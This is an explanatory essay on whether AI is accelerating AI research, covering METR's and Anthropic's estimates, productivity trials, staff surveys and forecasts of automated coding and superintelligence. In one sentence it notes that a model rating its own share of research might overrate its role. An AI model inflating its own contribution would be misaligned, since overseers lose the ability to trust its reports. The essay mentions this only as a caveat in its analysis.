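Another possibility is that Anthropic trains its models with its own benchmarks in mind, which would raise their scores on its index more than on Epoch's. Forecasting AI Futures suggested this about Mythos Preview. METR considered nearly the opposite, that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. This could explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, though METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low.

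The two indexes are therefore compatible. Anthropic has probably sped up more than the industry as a whole, and more in programming than in other fields. A steady public trend is only slight evidence that the feedback loop is weak, but it is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure of 1.9 to AI in general.

### From more code to faster research

The most widely quoted figures on automation are about code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also notes that these figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

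The gain in research is smaller still, for three reasons. Some of the extra code, such as small tools that nobody would once have bothered to make, is less valuable than the code people used to write by hand. Engineers also spend time reading results, discussing plans and deciding what to try next. And research depends on computing power as well as labour.

Suppose that eight times as much code amounts to three times as much useful programming, and that programming used to take half of an engineer's time. By Amdahl's law, the engineer works 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5 times as fast. If labour and compute are equally important to research and compute stays fixed, research goes only about 1.2 times as fast. That result is nearly the same whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, because the increase in labour is small.

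More generous assumptions give a larger speedup. If all the extra code is as useful as the old code, and programming used to take 80% of the time, the engineer becomes 3.3 times as fast. Research then becomes 1.5 times as fast if labour and compute are complements (with an elasticity of 0.5), or twice as fast if they are close substitutes (with an elasticity of 2). So eight times as much code is compatible with METR's estimate that the pace has doubled, but only if nearly every assumption is favourable.

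Tom's Hardware reports two other internal results. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In a test where each new model has to speed up a piece of training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

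The second result does measure engineering skill, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with, unlike a company's most important code.

### What people report and what trials find

Staff reports give the largest figures. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff who used Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

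METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited its own earlier finding that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that remains the clearest warning about self-reports. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

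The tasks therefore took about one and a half times as long as the programmers believed. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a reported 12-fold gain to eightfold, so the error can't by itself explain the gap between the staff polls and METR's estimate. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same as AI improves, and someone who reports a 12-fold gain may be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most.

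The trial is weak evidence of AI's direct effect today, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 and knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and described the new data in a February progress report (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

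Those results probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its experiment could no longer measure by how much. This kind of experiment is the best way to measure the benefit, but it becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

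Other outside estimates lie between the trials and the polls. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the announcement of Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time it was written. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. On one straightforward interpretation, a gain of that size means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. The writer considers such a gain very unlikely.

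These estimates concern labour, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. They also predate the models behind METR's latest figures. Even so, an engineering gain of 1.6 in the spring is somewhat hard to reconcile with a doubling of the overall pace of progress by October. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly over the summer, or one of the estimates is wrong.

### How much research AI can do by itself

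Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and a model might overrate its own role or misjudge what mattered.

The figure is consistent with METR's finding that AI makes no highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training, if the work Claude leads is mostly routine. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any human time, and had no effect on the rest, the staff could do about 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. For output to double, most of the increase would still have to come from AI's help with work that people lead, or from something other than AI.

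OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to OpenAI's own data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

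Naam noted that, without help, OpenAI's models were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. "A few days" and "15 minutes" can both be accurate, because a researcher who checks and corrects the work can get a useful result from a system that would usually fail alone. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because, while every long task needs a person's attention, the number of researchers limits how much work a company can delegate to agents, however many it runs.

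Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data should replace benchmarks as the guide to AI's abilities. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and he thinks real work is much messier. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's time horizons would predict. He reports that task lengths in Google's internal data are also shorter than the benchmarks suggest.

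This is a strong objection to reading a time horizon as the length of job that an AI can take over, but a weaker one to METR's findings about Anthropic, because AI can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures of the same detail and quality. A few months is a short time to measure a trend, and the mix of tasks can change. As researchers trust their agents more, they may give them harder work, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents improve.

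*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) is the closest outside test of whole research projects. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

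Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harder to satisfy. Anthropic's internal models have also improved since then. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's data and with what Anthropic's staff told METR. AI can now do most of the engineering in a research project but is much less reliable at producing a finding that experts accept.

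## When superintelligence is expected

Few forecasters put a date on superintelligence. Most surveys cover AGI, and AI companies mostly give dates for automated AI research, which leaves open how long superintelligence would take after that. The table lists these events separately. The AGI dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and from Metaculus. The dates for automated research come from Chan and colleagues and from one of their co-authors, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*. The remaining forecasts are by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

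| Who and when | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | None stated |
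| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI does research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | AI automates coding | Median mid-2028 | Not clearly stated |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland), April 2026 | AI automates coding | Median mid-2030 | Not clearly stated |
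| AI Futures Project (Lifland), December 2025 | Superintelligence | 30% within one year, 60% within three | AI has already automated coding |

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median estimate of when is 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is also strict, so a system that outperformed nearly every lawyer and programmer but only half of all translators wouldn't count.

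Small changes in wording can move such dates by decades. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. AI Impacts published another survey in 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, a year before programmers began to hand whole projects to AI agents.

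Metaculus forecasters put the "first general AI system" four years after "weakly general AI", though neither question is about superintelligence. The later milestone has a harder test, which includes assembling a model car. By 4 September its forecast date had slipped to February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's latest update, even though companies had released stronger models over the summer.

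### Dates for automated AI research

Clark writes that he came to his estimate reluctantly, after looking at the public evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated system of research agents by 2028, according to Lermen (2026), who warns that statements from commercial laboratories need context. Both men work for companies that are trying to build such systems, so their forecasts are partly plans.

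The opinions of people at the leading AI companies are still some evidence. As the AI Futures Project argues, if none of them expected AI to automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Since some of them do expect it, that must be at least slight evidence in favour.

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and 21 co-authors claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that even full automation in that time is a serious possibility. The co-authors include Clark and Pachocki, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

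Their date of mid-2028 comes from extending METR's time horizons, and they call such extrapolations tentative. In a similar calculation, if the best models had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, five doublings would take it to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That would happen around the end of 2027 with one doubling every four months, in mid-2027 with one every three months, and in early 2029 at the older pace of one every seven months. The date depends only modestly on the doubling time, as long as the trend continues. A bigger uncertainty is whether a model that succeeds half the time on METR's well-specified tasks can do research.

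Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow that the number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all the computing power OpenAI has for running models would go to research, leaving none for customers.

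They are much less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research, above the threshold of 1, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below it. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They have no data on which tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much steps such as training runs would slow AI progress. They think AI's productivity gains are probably approaching the level an explosion requires but have not yet reached it. They give no date for superintelligence, and note that AI could be superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman in general.

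### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's model covers superintelligence. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's whole programming staff. A later milestone is an AI that matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Such an AI could do all AI research without people.

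The model's last milestone is superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Few other definitions specify a margin, but this one still needs a scale for measuring the two leads.

Lifland's odds imply a 40% chance that superintelligence would take more than three years after an automated coder, or never arrive. In some of the simulations, the explosion stops and AI needs more computing power to go further. Kokotajlo expects a quicker process, mainly because he thinks AI's research taste will improve faster. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland calculates that using his own lower figure for that rate of improvement in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75. If an automated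 coder arrives in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's one-year gap would put superintelligence in about mid-2029. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, though, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses.

The two men also disagree about how capable an automated coder has to be. Kokotajlo thinks it must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year. Lifland's figure is 125 years, partly because he wants higher reliability and partly because he counts the time of many people working in parallel. Switching from Kokotajlo's figure to Lifland's delays the automated coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model's delay is shorter because it assumes that the doublings speed up. The forecast therefore depends heavily on assumed acceleration, which critics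 of an intelligence explosion also dispute.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the simplest version assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is a speed-up of 20, so the number of months left is

*D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)),

where *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's best guesses are a speed-up of 2 today and a doubling time of 5 months. The table applies the formula to these and to some other figures he discusses, counting from August 2026.

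| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's best guess) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| 4 (from an Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |

The threshold matters less than the other two numbers. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the first date by less than four months.

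A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected in the comments that speeding up programmers is different from doing without them, since a tool that makes a programmer 20 times as fast still produces nothing without one. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing everything. That seems reasonable if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but they might be much harder.

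The AI Futures Project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and got dates similar to those from programming speed and time horizons, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the same forecasters supplied the inputs for each method, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Overall, their dates became slightly earlier in August. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. In the same update, the forecast jump to superintelligence became somewhat slower because the model now includes the time needed to train each new system.

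The forecasters also now state that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. This assumption explains some of the gap between their dates and the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, but probably not most of it. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies want a different course, and have signed a statement calling for ways to manage the speed of development.

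### Why AI researchers disagree

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to take part in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. The study does not give a median date, but it explains the disagreement better than a list of dates could.

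Most participants expected AI to get good at coding first, then do parts of research under human direction, and eventually run whole research projects. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove.

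Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was judging ideas. AI can produce them easily, but somebody has to pick out the rare one that matters, and human experts with decades of experience struggle to do that. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

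Participants also thought that people's views depended on where they worked. Researchers at the companies had seen earlier predictions of failure proved wrong, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Some company researchers added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so agreement within a company is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement within a university department is also weaker evidence if people there feel unable to disagree.

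Field and colleagues chose people who had worked on related topics, and found ten of them through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, so the share who were worried, 20 out of 25, can't be generalized to all AI researchers. The interviews took place just before a large improvement in coding agents. One company researcher guessed that the length of tasks AI could handle had to double about five more times to reach 40 hours. By July 2026 the best models were completing tasks of 12 to 24 hours, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Three or four of those doublings had therefore taken less than a year.

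### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from the physical world, and that AI will need to learn models of that world. If he is right, nobody can predict superintelligence by extrapolating from the progress of language models. Superintelligence could still arrive soon, because even language models that never reach human-level intelligence might become good enough at programming and running experiments to help people find an approach that does reach it.

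In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview with Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI lacked abilities such as continual learning, which lets a new employee improve over months on the job. Two months later he tried the latest coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, but Karpathy was writing about programming, and he could be astonished by a coding tool and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

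As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning in those two months. The agents improved because companies used more data and computing power, and the models became less likely to fail at each step of a long task. So AI can do a great deal of valuable work without continual learning, though superintelligence might still require it. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he told readers of the AI Futures Project's model that he finds two especially plausible: that AI lacks continual learning, and that it needs far more data than people do.

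The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, has argued for years that neural networks are too unreliable. A rule of thumb from METR, reported by Wiblin, supports this concern. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks of a certain length, it completes about a third of them every time, another third some of the time, and the rest never. Trying again helps only with the middle group. A company couldn't dismiss its programmers while AI always failed at a third of their work.

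Wiblin also points out that the people METR times are new to the code they work on. Someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks, in which case a 16-hour horizon would correspond to less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of the horizon, which take about 13 months at the recent pace. If the trend continues, objections of this kind delay the forecast by a year or two.

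An objection to the trend itself could matter much more. Progress has been fastest in work that a computer can check automatically, whereas running a business gives much slower and less certain feedback. In one experiment, AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin reports that AI still struggles with such jobs. If research is more like running a café than fixing software, forecasts based on progress in coding will be too early. How long this gap will last is one of the main open questions.

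### Claims that the singularity has begun

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk both claimed in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started".

The claim is true if the word only means that AI helps to build better AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to this. To some observers, it looks like the beginning of the feedback loop Good described. Others see it as more mundane, comparable to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

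If the singularity means self-sustaining acceleration, Altman's chief scientist, Pachocki, has co-authored a paper that takes the opposite view. The paper, by Chan and colleagues, puts current productivity gains below the threshold for such acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is also consistent with a feedback loop well below that threshold.

People sometimes use "singularity" to mean a point beyond which they can't imagine the future. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that it was a good term because the researcher couldn't picture the result of something "self-improving so quickly". In this sense, the singularity depends on what forecasters can foresee, so two people could agree about everything AI can do but disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

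### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2050, but the dates of some older forecasts have passed. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated from the computing power of the brain that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, but that judgment is premature because only one of these dates, 2010, has passed, and it was wrong.

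More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. A model Davidson built some years ago predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

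Even predictions for a single year have gone out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives a January 2026 forecast that the longest 50% time horizon reported by METR, then just under five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of December. By early March that forecast already looked too low. Similarly, by the time Wiblin published a video on why experts' dates for AGI were getting later, the dates were moving earlier again.

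*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its schedule matched Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the coding in early 2026, and was about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated both the public's interest in AI and how much AI was already speeding up research. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

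The forecasters have also changed their minds. In 2025, Lifland's median for an AI slightly more capable than an automated coder was 2030. In December he expected the automated coder in mid-2032, and by April 2026 he had moved it back to 2030. The December change came from a new model that gave dates three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's effect on research. The AI Futures Project attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. A median that moves two years in a few months is weak evidence for choosing between 2028 and 2030, though it may still be good enough to distinguish arrival in the next decade from arrival at the end of the century.

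Dates from simple extrapolation are even less stable. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that if AI companies' revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly world output, around the end of 2031. In July 2026 Wiblin did a similar calculation for Anthropic alone and got early 2028. Neither treats the result as a prediction, but the difference between them shows how much a few months of unusual growth can change the date.

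All the forecasts in the first table predate METR's November report, which should probably bring Kokotajlo's date forward a little. He chose a doubling time of five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought that AI's contribution was growing more slowly than the staff surveys suggested. One of them was Ryan Greenblatt, whose own prediction for this year was well below METR's estimate, although METR measured a company's overall progress rather than the speed of its programmers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Kokotajlo used 3.5 months because of the report, his simple formula would give November 2027 instead of May 2028. That six-month change is small compared with the two decades between his dates and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.
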